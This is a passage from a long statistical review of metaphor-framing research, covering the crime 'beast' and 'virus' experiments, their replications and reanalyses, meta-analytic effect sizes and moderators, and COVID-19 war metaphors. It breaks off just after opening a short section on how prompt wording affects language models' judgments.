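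The usual p-value assumes the researcher chose the model before seeing the data. Stepwise selection tries many models on the same answers and keeps the best one, so a term that looks strong by luck is more likely to stay in, and its p-value tends to be too small. Estimates from the selected model can also be unstable. *Metaphors Affect Reasoning* (Thibodeau, Iyiewaure and Boroditsky, 2015), a conference version of the reply, analyses the same 876 people. Under the old coding, it reports a coefficient of 1.031 for the frame (p = 0.031), while the journal version reports 0.958 (p = 0.046).

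A more serious problem is that the p-value of 0.041 tests the frame's effect only among women. The model for the new coding included an interaction between frame and sex, with women as the baseline, so the frame's coefficient of −0.474 compares women who read "virus" with women who read "beast". Adding the interaction term of 0.478 gives the effect for men, which is almost exactly zero. Men made up a little over half the sample, so the average effect is about −0.2. That matches the simple gap between 34.0% and 29.6%, which has a p-value of 0.16.

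Thibodeau and Boroditsky presented the coefficient as the effect of the metaphor and gave those two percentages alongside it, so a reader would assume that 0.041 was the p-value for the difference between the percentages. There is also no good evidence that the metaphor worked only on women, since the interaction was not significant either (p = 0.116).

Other models in the reply have the same problem. For Steen and colleagues' data alone, the selected model included an interaction between frame and reading time, so its p-value of 0.036 applies to somebody who spent no time reading the report. The model for the old coding included an interaction with age, so its p-value applies to a reader aged zero. The simple comparison for the old coding is also significant, so the backwards effect doesn't depend on the model, but the effect in the predicted direction does. Within each sample, the simple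 gap in that direction is about 5 points, with p-values of roughly 0.28 for Steen and colleagues' data and 0.23 for the new experiment. Combining the two gaps, so that each reader is compared only with others in the same study, gives a p-value of about 0.11.

### Taking the ambiguous option away

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran a second new experiment so that their case wouldn't depend on one ambiguous policy. They gave 521 people the original text and only two options, street patrols or education reform. Among people who read the beast version, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus version, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap between Republicans (70.7%) and Democrats (48.8%) was 22 points.

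The reported p-value of 0.039 again comes from a test of a slightly different question. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted a choice as matching if a beast reader picked patrols or a virus reader picked education, and tested whether the share of matching choices differed from 50%. That benchmark is right only if the two groups are the same size or the two options are equally popular. If everyone prefers patrols and more people read the beast version, more than half of all choices will match even if the metaphor has no effect.

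The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but its percentages and test statistic fit only one combination, in which 175 of 287 beast readers and 125 of 234 virus readers chose patrols. With those groups, about 50.8% of choices would match the metaphor even if it had no effect. Comparing the two groups directly gives z = 1.74 and p = 0.08, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 16 points. This is weaker than the published result but still the most useful evidence in the reply for the predicted effect. The two policies are at opposite ends of the scale, so no recoding could reverse the answer.

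### What each side can claim

Steen and colleagues have more than a non-significant result, because their largest experiment excludes the 11-point gap of 2013. That experiment used the original text and coding, and the gap was 6 points in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with a 95% interval from 17 points in that direction to 4 points in the predicted one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had published the coding only a year earlier, so Steen and colleagues could hardly have been expected to know that it was out of date.

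The 2014 study doesn't show that the metaphor had no influence on readers, because its own data contain a shift toward neighbourhood watches among those who read the virus version. The scoring missed that shift because it put neighbourhood watches and more patrols in the same category. The test of the supporting metaphors is also inconclusive, since removing those phrases could hardly weaken an effect that the scoring hadn't detected.

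Thibodeau and Boroditsky can claim that a small effect in the predicted direction is plausible. Their case looks best when all three samples are pooled, which they did not test directly. With the new coding for the two five-option samples, and each sample weighted by its precision, the average gap is about 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11, p ≈ 0.02). If neighbourhood watches count as enforcement, the same calculation gives −1 point (interval −7 to 4).

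The claim therefore depends on how well the new coding can be justified. The raters were separate from the people whose answers were in dispute, and there were seven times as many of them as in 2011. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky collected the new ratings after they had seen which option produced the difference, and the gap disappears when the ratings themselves replace the two categories. Their statement that the experiments "pinpoint the cause of a reported null effect" is too strong, because their positive result depends on the coding just as much as the null result did.

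The reanalysis also leaves out part of the public data, covering only people who read the original text with the beast or virus metaphor. Recoding the answers of people who read "problem" might have shown whether one metaphor or both moved opinion, and recoding those of people who read the plainer text would have reopened the question about supporting metaphors.

### The German replication

The dispute led Christmann and Göhring, two psychologists at Heidelberg, to try the experiment again. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) repeated the first experiment of 2011, with its longer metaphors and open question, so it can't settle how to code neighbourhood watches. Christmann and Göhring translated the report into German and analysed the answers of 115 people, mostly students. Half read that crime "is" a beast or a virus, and half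 that it is "like" one, but this difference in wording had no overall effect.

Christmann and Göhring planned for a medium effect (w = 0.3), for which 88 people would be enough. The original effect was about 0.18, and detecting that with 80% power would have required roughly 240 people. They avoided a larger sample because, they argued, purely coincidental differences may come out as significant with very many people. This is mistaken, because when there is no effect, a test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. The way to deal with differences that are significant but trivial is to look at the effect size, not to recruit fewer people.

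In the German study, 30 of the 115 answers (26%) gave equal weight to enforcement and reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had found such ties only occasionally in 2011. Christmann and Göhring's scoring made ties more likely, because they divided each side into three kinds of measure and gave at most one point for each kind, so two similar proposals earned only one point. They excluded the ties, arguing that splitting so many between enforcement and reform would blur the difference between the two categories.

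Among the 85 answers that remained, 19 of 44 beast readers (43%) and 10 of 41 virus readers (24%) proposed enforcement. The p-value was 0.034 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.07. Christmann and Göhring acknowledged that the difference was not significant when they followed the original procedure. Splitting the mixed answers as in 2011 gives 45% against 32%, with a p-value of about 0.16. They still described the study as a successful replication and concluded that "Metaphors do indeed frame reasoning."

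The gap points the same way as the original, but the sample is so small that the result is compatible with both an effect of the original size and no effect. The study therefore adds a little support for the 2011 finding, but much less than the word "successful" suggests.

FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, a searchable atlas of more than 4,400 findings and the attempts to repeat them, lists one replication of the 2011 paper by Thibodeau and Boroditsky. This is the German study, whose outcome is given as "successful" with a note that the outcome comes from the abstract. The abstract mentions neither the one-tailed test nor the missing quarter of the answers. The entry also omits the four Dutch and American experiments, which were presented as a follow-up to the 2013 paper. FORRT warns that its coverage is incomplete and that an entry is not a verdict on a paper, but anyone who looks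 up the 2011 study there will find one replication, listed as successful, and no failures.

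## How large is the effect when all the studies are pooled?

Metaphors shift people's answers on average, but only slightly. Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, put the advantage of a metaphor over plain wording at between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The most detailed of the three found an advantage of 0.04 for metaphors of a few words, like those in the crime reports.

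### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

A meta-analyst converts each study's result to a common scale, such as Cohen's d, and averages the results, giving more weight to more precise ones. The simplest version, the fixed-effect model, assumes every study measures the same true effect and results differ only by chance. If a study divides N people into two equal groups, its estimate of a small d has a variance of about 4/N. Its weight is one divided by that variance, or about N/4, so a study of 10,000 people counts 100 times as much as a study of 100.

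Assuming one true effect hardly suits research on metaphor, where one experiment describes the euro crisis as a war and another describes geoengineering as a natural process. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. It estimates the average of the true effects and their variance, τ² (tau squared). Each study's weight becomes 1/(4/N + τ²), which brings the weights of large and small studies closer together.

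Suppose the study of 100 people found a d of 0.50 and the study of 10,000 found 0.05. The fixed-effect average is 0.05. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 (τ² = 0.04), a random-effects model gives the large study only twice the weight of the small one, and the average rises to 0.20. Brugman and colleagues used a random-effects model in their 2019 meta-analysis and called it the more conservative option. Its confidence intervals are usually wider, but its average can be higher. If journals publish small studies mainly when the results are striking, the model gives those results extra influence.

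In their data, I², the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain, was 69%. Because I² is a proportion, it doesn't show how far apart the true effects are. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) used the same 91 studies to calculate a prediction interval, which shows this by giving the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. They put the average at r = 0.070, with a confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.094, but the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.119 to 0.254, or roughly −0.24 to 0.53 in terms of d. If the true effects follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of them are in the opposite direction from the one the metaphor suggests. The average is therefore well established, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular metaphor.

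### Three estimates of the average

Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average effect on attitudes of r = 0.07, though they reported 0.42 for metaphors used under "optimal conditions". The metaphors had no demonstrable effect on how competent the speaker seemed. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) report that Van Stee (2018) found r = 0.09 in studies from 2001 to 2015. The correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 correspond to d values of about 0.14 and 0.18.

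Brugman and colleagues looked only at political topics and verbal messages. Across 91 studies from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants, they found an average d of 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.14). If half of all readers would support a policy after reading a plain text, an effect of that size would add 4 or 5 percentage points. The three estimates agree fairly well, although two of them, Van Stee's and Brugman's, cover overlapping years and probably share some studies.

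Brugman and colleagues counted an effect as positive if opinions moved toward the position that the metaphor implied. They identified that position from the original studies' descriptions of the materials and, where available, their hypotheses. They had no obvious alternative, but a researcher who settles on a hypothesis after seeing the data can present a shift in either direction as the expected one.

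Brugman and colleagues also required every study to have a baseline version without the metaphor. They excluded Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 experiments, which had none. The rule would also exclude the policy-choice experiments of 2013. All four of Steen and colleagues' experiments qualified because some of their participants read that crime was a "problem". The pooled average therefore includes the best-known failure to find the crime effect but not the original finding.

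This is awkward, but the rule is sound because the two designs measure different things. If "beast" pushes readers one way and "virus" pushes them the other, the gap between the two groups is the sum of both shifts. The 11-point gap of 2013 corresponds to a d of about 0.24, or 0.12 per metaphor if each moved readers equally far from neutral. The effect of each crime metaphor would then be about average for the whole collection, but well above average for metaphors only a few words long.

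Brugman and colleagues wrote that their result challenged popular claims about political metaphors, and cited a 2016 paper in which Thibodeau called extended metaphors "the home runs of persuasion". *The Psychology of Framing*, which Thibodeau co-wrote with four others, cites all three meta-analyses and concludes that metaphors are "(slightly) more persuasive" than comparable literal language.

### Words, concepts and kinds of opinion

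The average of 0.11 combines two kinds of studies. In 55 studies, researchers varied metaphorical words, for example by describing politics with "battle", "fight" and "attack". In the other 36, they varied what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, such as a "strategy frame", which presents an election as a military contest by focusing on the candidates' tactics.

| Comparison with a non-metaphorical version | Studies | d | 95% interval | People needed per group |
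|---|---|---|---|---|
| All metaphorical frames | 91 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 1,300 |
| Words | 55 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 9,800 |
| Concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 320 |
| All frames, effect on beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.46 | 190 |
| All frames, effect on attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 1,600 |
| All frames, effect on intentions | 10 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.27 | 1,600 |
| Words, effect on beliefs | 16 | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 220 |
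| Words, effect on attitudes | 44 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 | 17,400 |

*The last column, calculated from d, is for two equal groups and 80% power.*

Brugman and colleagues suggest that concepts have a larger effect than a few words because concepts shape the whole message. That is probably right, but a text built around a different concept often contains different information too. An article with a strategy frame may report that politicians are "using the issue to gain votes". A reader who becomes more cynical after reading this is responding to a claim about the politicians' motives, and would probably respond the same way if the claim didn't suggest a war.

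Brugman and colleagues' method for identifying these frames adds to the doubt. They looked up each frame's name in a dictionary and counted the frame as metaphorical if the name had a more concrete basic meaning than the political topic. A "view frame" qualified because a view is literally something one sees from a particular place, but an "issue frame" did not. The classification therefore depended on what the original researchers had called their frame, and a study that used another name for the same text might have been left out of the sample. The 0.22 is best read as the average effect of a mixed group of political frames with metaphorical names, while the 0.04 is much closer to a measure of metaphor itself.

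Results also differed by type of opinion. Brugman and colleagues counted factual beliefs, blame and perceived threat as beliefs, and policy preferences as attitudes. For metaphorical words, the effect was 0.27 on beliefs but only 0.03 on attitudes. A war metaphor might make a problem seem more threatening while hardly changing what people want the government to do about it. The crime experiments asked about policies, so their closest match in the meta-analysis is 0.03, a shift of one or two percentage points.

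The larger figure for beliefs is also much less certain. If all 23 studies of beliefs were of average size and shared one true effect, the standard error of the average would have been about 0.02. The reported standard error was 0.09, which implies the true effects had a standard deviation of around 0.4. Some metaphors must have changed beliefs considerably, while others probably had no effect or the opposite effect.

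The estimated effect of metaphors on intentions, such as the intention to vote, was 0.10, the same as for attitudes. Brugman and colleagues concluded that metaphors had no effect on intentions because the confidence interval included zero, but with only 10 studies of intentions, they had too little data to tell whether the two effects differed. None of the 91 studies measured what people actually did.

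### Are studies with small effects missing?

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results than non-significant ones. A pooled average then overstates the true effect, however many studies go into it. To reduce this bias, Brugman and colleagues also searched for dissertations, conference papers and book chapters, which supplied 23 of their 91 studies. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in the other sources, where the interval included zero. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

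They also ran several formal tests, which gave conflicting results. Two of these, a rank correlation and Egger's regression, showed clearly that smaller studies reported larger effects. This pattern is expected under publication bias, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance.

A third test, trim and fill, uses a plot of each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the points should be roughly symmetrical around the average, so a gap on one side suggests missing studies. The method detected one missing study, and adding it left the average at 0.11. Brugman and colleagues also drew a p-curve, which shows how the significant p-values are distributed below 0.05. Most were very small, which is the pattern expected when effects are real. When researchers have tried different analyses until one gave a significant result, many p-values fall just under 0.05.

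These answers conflict less than they seem to. Smaller studies can report larger effects for reasons other than bias, for example because their stimulus texts differ more strongly. Trim and fill infers the missing studies from the shape of the plot, which is unreliable when the true effects vary as much as they do here. The p-curve leaves out every non-significant result, so it can't show how many such results went unpublished. It does show that some of the metaphors had real effects, but the average could still be inflated.

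Brugman and colleagues accepted that the true average could be below 0.11, but their only corrected figure came from trim and fill. The 0.05 from outside journals gives a rough idea of how low the true average might be. In the neighbouring field of framing in moral judgments, Flusberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average d fell from 0.50 to 0.22 after correction for publication bias.

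### How many people would a study need?

To detect an effect of size d with 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05, a study with two equal groups needs 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d², or about 15.7/d², people per group. Halving the effect size therefore quadruples the required sample. A study would need about 1,300 people per group to detect the overall average effect of 0.11, and about 9,800 per group to detect the effect for metaphorical words.

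The 91 studies had 382 participants on average. With two groups of 191, a study has about a 19% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. The studies of metaphorical words averaged 366 participants, which gives a 7% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, barely above the 5% expected if the metaphor had no effect. Splitting the same number of participants into more than two groups lowers the chance of detecting a difference between any two of them. Steen and colleagues' largest experiment, with 1,026 people and three frames, had about a 30% chance of detecting an average-sized difference between one metaphor and the "problem" version.

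One failed experiment is therefore weak evidence against a metaphor of average strength. One success is also weak evidence about how strong a metaphor is, because an effect in a word study of typical size is significant only if d reaches about 0.2, five times the pooled average.

The 55 studies of metaphorical words had 20,116 participants in total, only slightly more than a single study would need to detect their average effect. A study needs fewer people if it measures opinions beforehand or has each person respond to several texts. Using several texts also helps because an experiment with 20,000 readers and one pair of texts would give a precise estimate only for that pair. The wide prediction interval means that the effect might be quite different for another pair.

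### Metaphor beside other kinds of framing

Framing in general can have larger effects than metaphor. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 political experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. Many political frames give readers different reasons for an opinion. For example, one version of a news story may treat a rally as a matter of free speech and another as a threat to public order. However, the effects were small in studies where participants saw competing frames, as voters usually do, and the effects on behaviour were negligible.

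The size of the gain-loss framing effect depends heavily on the task. Flusberg and colleagues cite a pooled d of 0.52 for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem. This is a medium effect, less than half the size of the original. Framing makes almost no difference in persuasive messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting. O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average effect of r = 0.016 across 165 such comparisons involving 50,780 people, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

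In an early study from 1987, Meyerowitz and Chaiken gave college women a pamphlet about breast self-examination that stressed either what they would gain by doing it or what they would lose by not doing it. Women who read the loss version intended more strongly to examine themselves, and four months later they had done so more often. When later researchers pooled the studies of messages encouraging breast cancer detection, the advantage of loss framing was r = 0.06. They found no measurable advantage in messages about detecting skin cancer or dental problems.

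Framing affects people's feelings more than their decisions. Nabi and colleagues (2019), in *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, pooled 25 studies and found that gain frames increased positive emotions (d = 0.31) and loss frames increased negative ones (d = 0.22). Researchers may therefore find a clear effect on how a message makes people feel, even though they find hardly any on what people say they will do.

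Claims about behaviour need particular care. On the eve of the 2008 presidential election, Bryan and colleagues asked registered voters in California how important it was either "to vote" or "to be a voter". Official records later showed that 82% of the first group and 96% of the second had voted. Flusberg and colleagues report that other researchers have since failed to replicate this effect, but also note that exact replications are difficult to conduct in the field.

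Some researchers still describe political metaphors as powerful, perhaps partly because of their methods. In *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, Boeynaems and colleagues (2017) reviewed 109 studies by critical discourse analysts and experimenters. The discourse analysts, who interpret metaphors in speeches, news reports and other texts, typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor. The experimenters, who measure how people respond to metaphors, reported weaker and less consistent effects.

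Discourse analysts also studied more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters did, and took them more often from real events, so the experiments may have tested unusually mild examples. However, discourse analysts usually have no comparison group. They can show what conclusion a metaphor suggests, but not how many readers reach it or would have reached it without the metaphor. Stronger metaphors also don't always persuade more people. In a 2021 experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, Hart found that a far-right message with violent and dehumanising metaphors, such as a "plague" of immigrants, made people more favourable to immigration.

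## Can anyone say in advance when a metaphor will work?

Nobody can yet reliably predict when a metaphor will work. To explain why a metaphor changes opinions in one study and not in the next, researchers have proposed many moderators, which are conditions that make an effect stronger, weaker or absent. Some are features of the text, such as how many linked metaphors it contains, how early the first one comes and how unusual it is. Others are features of the reader, such as political leaning, awareness of the metaphor and strength of prior opinion. Most have some support, but results often conflict on whether a given moderator strengthens or weakens the effect.

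### Longer, earlier or fresher metaphors

In *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*, Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues (2015) used the two crime metaphors to test whether a text that keeps returning to a metaphor persuades more people than a text that uses it once. They reasoned that an extended metaphor may be deliberate, inviting readers to think about crime as a beast or a virus. They ran one experiment for each metaphor, with 354 and 361 people, and wrote five versions of each text with increasing numbers of metaphorical sentences. Participants then rated how well various policies would work.

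If extending a metaphor helps, ratings of the matching policies should rise from version to version. In one experiment they tended to do so after adjustment for political affiliation. In the other, the only trend was in ratings of policies that did not match the metaphor. With about 70 readers per version, a comparison of two versions had 80% power only for a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. A 2017 reanalysis of Steen and colleagues' data reported framing effects that the original analyses had missed, but it did not support the idea that readers remember extended metaphors better.

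Liu and Chen (2023), in *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages*, found something closer to the reverse. They described phone and online fraud in China as a war, as a disease or in plain terms. A longer message full of metaphorical expressions had no detectable framing effect on 547 people, while a short message with a single metaphorical word had some effect on another 604. The messages differed in both length and number of metaphors, so either could explain the result.

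The findings on placement are more consistent. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's metaphor changed people's answers when it came at the start of the crime report but not when it came at the end, though they tested the two positions on separate samples. In their meta-analysis, Sopory and Dillard also list early use among the conditions that help a metaphor work.

In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) predicted that fresh metaphors would raise support for a policy by making a text more enjoyable, and that familiar ones would do so by making it seem clearer and more credible. Participants read an invented opinion piece urging the United Nations to intervene in a war between two fictional countries. Depending on the version, the war might leave the region "trapped" (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" (a fresh one) or "involved" (plain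 wording).

In the first experiment, with 331 people, the fresh metaphors raised ratings of clarity and credibility from 5.28 to 5.63 on a seven-point scale, an effect Ahrens and colleagues had expected from the familiar ones. People who gave higher ratings also supported the policy more, but this pattern did not recur in two further experiments, which used a shorter text and had 301 and 608 people. In both, readers found the fresh metaphors more novel, those who noticed the novelty liked the text more, and those who liked the text more supported the policy more.

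Finding the same chain twice is some evidence for it. But Ahrens and colleagues randomised only the wording, not how much people liked the text, and someone who already favoured intervention might like an article that argues for it. In the first experiment, agreement with sending troops was highest after the familiar metaphors (5.65), followed by the fresh metaphors (5.36) and plain wording (5.27).

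### The "optimal conditions"

Sopory and Dillard found r = 0.42 for metaphors that were novel, stood alone, came early and described a familiar subject. That is a d of about 0.93, a large effect by Cohen's standard. If the result held up, a writer could choose metaphors with some confidence.

Two of Sopory and Dillard's four conditions conflict with what other researchers expect. Their best case is a single metaphor, whereas Thibodeau favoured extended ones. It also involves a familiar subject, but researchers who study prior knowledge usually expect metaphors to help most with subjects people do not understand well.

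The figure may also rest on very few studies. Four conditions with two options each make 16 combinations. Even the 91 studies that Brugman and colleagues later collected would provide fewer than six per combination if divided equally. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 writing choices, such as whether to use humour, stories or metaphors. They calculated an average only where they had at least ten results. Only nine of the 30 choices had enough results for even one combination of two conditions. The highest of the 307 averages under one or two conditions was 0.32.

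Choosing the best combination after seeing the results also inflates the r of 0.42. Suppose that none of the four conditions mattered, that true effects varied as much as they do in Brugman and colleagues' collection, and that each combination contained two studies of 100 people. The best of the 16 combinations would still show an r of about 0.24 on average. This would not account for all of the 0.42, but it makes the figure a hypothesis to test in a new experiment rather than a forecast.

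### What readers already know and believe

A metaphor gives people something familiar to reason with, so it should matter most to those who know little about the subject. Liu and Chen describe an experiment in which Landau and colleagues compared a company's bankruptcy to a car crash. Readers blamed the chief executive more than after a plain description, but the effect was weaker among those who felt sure they understood bankruptcies.

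Liu and Chen used this idea to predict that metaphors would have more effect on people when neither they nor a close friend or relative had been a victim of telecom fraud. Among these people, the war metaphor did make fraud seem more severe than plain wording did. However, Liu and Chen had made the prediction for two metaphors and several outcomes, including fear of becoming a victim, intentions and support for policies, so one success among these comparisons is modest evidence for the idea.

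Researchers disagree about whether noticing a metaphor should strengthen or weaken its effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that metaphors work covertly, in which case readers need not notice them. But if deliberate metaphors work best, noticing should help. In their largest test, people who remembered the metaphor followed it no more than people who had forgotten it, so the test doesn't show that awareness helps or hurts.

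Brugman and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on the kind of participants, the research setting, the country or any of five topics across all the studies they collected. They found no sign that it did for metaphorical words. For metaphorical concepts, one of the eight tests was significant, with an effect of 0.11 in studies about science or education and 0.23 in the rest. Sixteen tests at the 0.05 level produce 0.8 false positives on average, so this result may well be due to chance.

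None of the features that Brugman and colleagues tested explains much of the variation among the results they collected. They took this lack of moderators as a sign that the effects were relatively consistent, which doesn't follow given how much the results varied. They could not test political preference or political knowledge, the moderators that matter most to this dispute, because too few studies had measured them.

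### War metaphors for COVID-19

During the pandemic, researchers could test the theory on a new topic. In March 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the nation six times in one speech that it was at war, and other leaders used similar language. Critics feared that such talk would make people accept authoritarian measures.

War metaphors also seemed likely to work. In *It's a war! It's a battle! It's a fight!*, Schnepf and Christmann (2021) cite an earlier proposal that a metaphor is especially effective if it calls up vivid knowledge, the audience shares that knowledge, and the comparison suits the culture. They judged that war metaphors typically meet all three conditions, and predicted that military language would increase fear of the coronavirus and support for restrictions. They tested this in the United States and Germany. In *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*,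 Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi (2021) ran a similar study in Italy.

| Study | People | Wording compared | Overall result | Differences between readers or texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panzeri and colleagues, Italy, June 2020 | 202 | War or neutral | No significant difference in warlike choices | War wording had more effect on right-leaning readers |
| Schnepf and Christmann, US, April 2020 | 174 | "Battle" or "struggle" | More support for social distancing after "struggle"; no difference on curfews or masks | Republicans thought the virus was spreading more slowly after "battle" |
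| Schnepf and Christmann, Germany, July 2020 | 476 | "War" or "struggle" | No significant difference | "War" did better in a personal story, "struggle" in a factual report |
| Schnepf and Christmann, US, July 2020 | 430 | "War" or "struggle" | More support for restrictions after "struggle" | None found |

Panzeri and colleagues gave people six short texts about problems such as vaccine distribution and fake news. The texts had war and neutral versions, and each war version contained four to six military expressions. After each text, participants chose three statements from a list of six, half of which suited a war, such as a temporary suspension of civil liberties. Out of a possible 18 warlike choices, people made 3.37 on average after the war versions and 3.04 after the neutral ones (p = 0.25). The difference is a d of about 0.15, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. The study therefore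 can't rule out a metaphor effect of average size, or one three times as large.

Panzeri and colleagues then analysed the two groups separately. Readers of the war versions made more warlike choices if they were further to the political right or relied more on social media and independent news channels. Neither pattern was significant among readers of the neutral versions, so Panzeri and colleagues concluded that the metaphor had influenced these two kinds of people. But they compared significance levels, the mistake Gelman described, without testing whether the patterns differed between the groups.

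Panzeri and colleagues also fitted a model to the whole sample, which includes the right test for politics. In that model, each step to the right on a seven-point scale went with 0.46 more warlike choices after the war versions and only 0.04 more after the neutral ones, a significant interaction (p = 0.01). They set the model aside, mainly because its predictors overlapped too much. But a frame normally overlaps with its own interactions, and this does not invalidate the test, so the evidence on politics is stronger than their published argument for it. The evidence on news sources is weaker than they argued, because the same model retained no interaction for social media and independent channels, whose users made more warlike choices under both wordings.

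This result is still only a lead, because Panzeri and colleagues considered 11 characteristics of their participants and described their hypotheses about these characteristics as "more exploratory than confirmatory". If none of the 11 mattered, independent tests would still have about a 10% chance of producing at least one interaction with a p-value of 0.01 or lower. The automated procedure that chose which terms to keep would raise that chance.

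The result is also the opposite of the one in the crime experiments, in which the metaphor influenced Republicans less than it did others. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that Republicans had already made up their minds about crime. Panzeri and colleagues replied that this could not apply to their study because the best way to handle a pandemic is not an ideological question. But they attributed their own result to right-wing readers already holding beliefs that suited the war metaphor. By that reasoning, Republicans should have responded readily to the description of crime as a beast, since they already favoured enforcement more than others did.

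Schnepf and Christmann's first American study doesn't support either pattern. Party made no detectable difference to how the wording affected support for policies. Republicans did react differently to "battle" when they estimated how fast the virus was spreading, but they saw less danger, not more. Schnepf and Christmann had no neutral control, so "struggle" could have done better among Americans because it raised support for restrictions or because military words lowered it. They later found that people connect war with the government's responsibility and struggle with their own. This might explain the result, but they collected those ratings after the experiments and said the explanation still needed testing.

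Their July studies come closest to a fair test of a moderator. They registered a prediction that military language would work better in an emotional story about a doctor, and "struggle" better in a factual report. In Germany, the interaction appeared in support for restrictions, one of the four outcomes in the main analysis. It was not significant in the United States, where the same design had 430 participants.

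### Do moderators make effects predictable?

A prediction interval is about the next similar study, while a confidence interval is only about the average. In a random-effects meta-analysis, the two are approximately:

- 95% confidence interval: average ± 2 × SE
- 95% prediction interval: average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

For the 91 metaphor studies, the standard error of the average (SE) is about 0.012 and the standard deviation of the true effects (τ) is about 0.09, both on the scale of r. So the confidence interval extends only 0.02 on either side of the average, while the prediction interval extends almost 0.19. Doubling the number of studies would shrink the confidence interval by nearly a third but leave the prediction interval almost unchanged.

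Grouping studies by a good moderator could narrow the prediction interval, because the true effects within each group would be more alike. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked whether this happens across their 30 message choices, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants.

| Averages calculated | Number | Median effect (r) | Median width of prediction interval | Intervals that include both directions |
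|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a moderator | 30 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 93% |
| Under one condition | 93 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 97% |
| Under two conditions | 214 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 99% |

Specifying conditions did not make the effects larger or more predictable. Even the most favourable conditions did not combine larger effects with narrower intervals. When O'Keefe and Hoeken picked the condition with the narrowest interval for each message choice, the median width fell from 0.52 to 0.40, but the median effect also fell, from 0.12 to 0.08. When they picked the condition with the largest effect, the intervals became slightly wider.

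The small number of studies in each group partly explains this disappointing result. A small group gives a less certain average and less information about τ, so its prediction interval is wider to begin with. With the figures for metaphor, the interval for a group of ten studies would be about a fifth wider than the interval for all 91, even if the moderator had no influence. O'Keefe and Hoeken also acknowledge that they could test only moderators that are easy to code from a research report, and no more than two at a time. Those moderators have not made persuasion predictable, but subtler ones, such as how risky a reader thinks an action is, might do better.

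### Explanation or excuse?

Defenders of metaphor framing can say that their theory predicts mixed results. If a metaphor works by bringing in what readers know about wars or beasts, its effect must depend on that knowledge, on the rest of the text and on what readers already think. O'Keefe and Hoeken's intervals give this defense some support, because when true effects vary this much, some replications will fail even if the original finding was correct. O'Keefe and Hoeken say it would be astonishing if none did.

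Critics can answer that any two studies differ in dozens of ways, so a defender can always blame a failure on one of them. The defender can say that the metaphor came too late, that the text had too few metaphors or too many, or that the readers were too conservative or not conservative enough. Each explanation may be reasonable by itself. But if a theory can accommodate conservatives responding either less or more than other people, neither result is evidence for it.

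A fair test is possible because the two sides expect different results from the next study. Before collecting data, a researcher names the moderator, the outcome and the direction of the difference, then tests the interaction in new participants. Suppose the researcher predicts that a metaphor will influence uncertain readers more than confident ones. If it moves uncertain readers by 8 percentage points and confident readers by 1, the interaction is 7 points, and the researcher checks whether its confidence interval excludes zero. If the interaction appears and then replicates in another sample, the evidence supports the moderator. If a large study rules out a difference of the predicted size, defenders can no longer use that moderator to explain earlier failures.

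Such a study has to be large. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that detecting an effect of r = 0.20 with 80% power requires 195 people, so a study with two kinds of reader needs 390. That is enough to detect the effect in one kind of reader, but the study needs about 750 people to also show that the effect is absent in the other kind and that the two differ. Most metaphors have weaker effects than this. Suppose a metaphor has the average effect of d = 0.11. If it affects only half of its readers, a study needs about 2,600 people to detect the difference between the halves. If it affects everyone, but one half twice as strongly as the other, the study needs about 23,000.

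To test whether a property of the metaphor, such as novelty, moderates the effect, the study also needs many fresh metaphors and many familiar ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken liken the usual design, with one text of each kind, to studying the differences between men and women by comparing one man with one woman.

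## Do reworded prompts change what language models judge?

Rewording a prompt often changes a language model's answer, but many of these changes go in no consistent direction, and a plain paraphrase can cause them too. The effect is more predictable when the new wording borrows one political side's vocabulary or names a possible answer. Researchers have hardly tested metaphors in prompts, although the crime metaphors helped inspire the claims about models.

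### The beast and virus text

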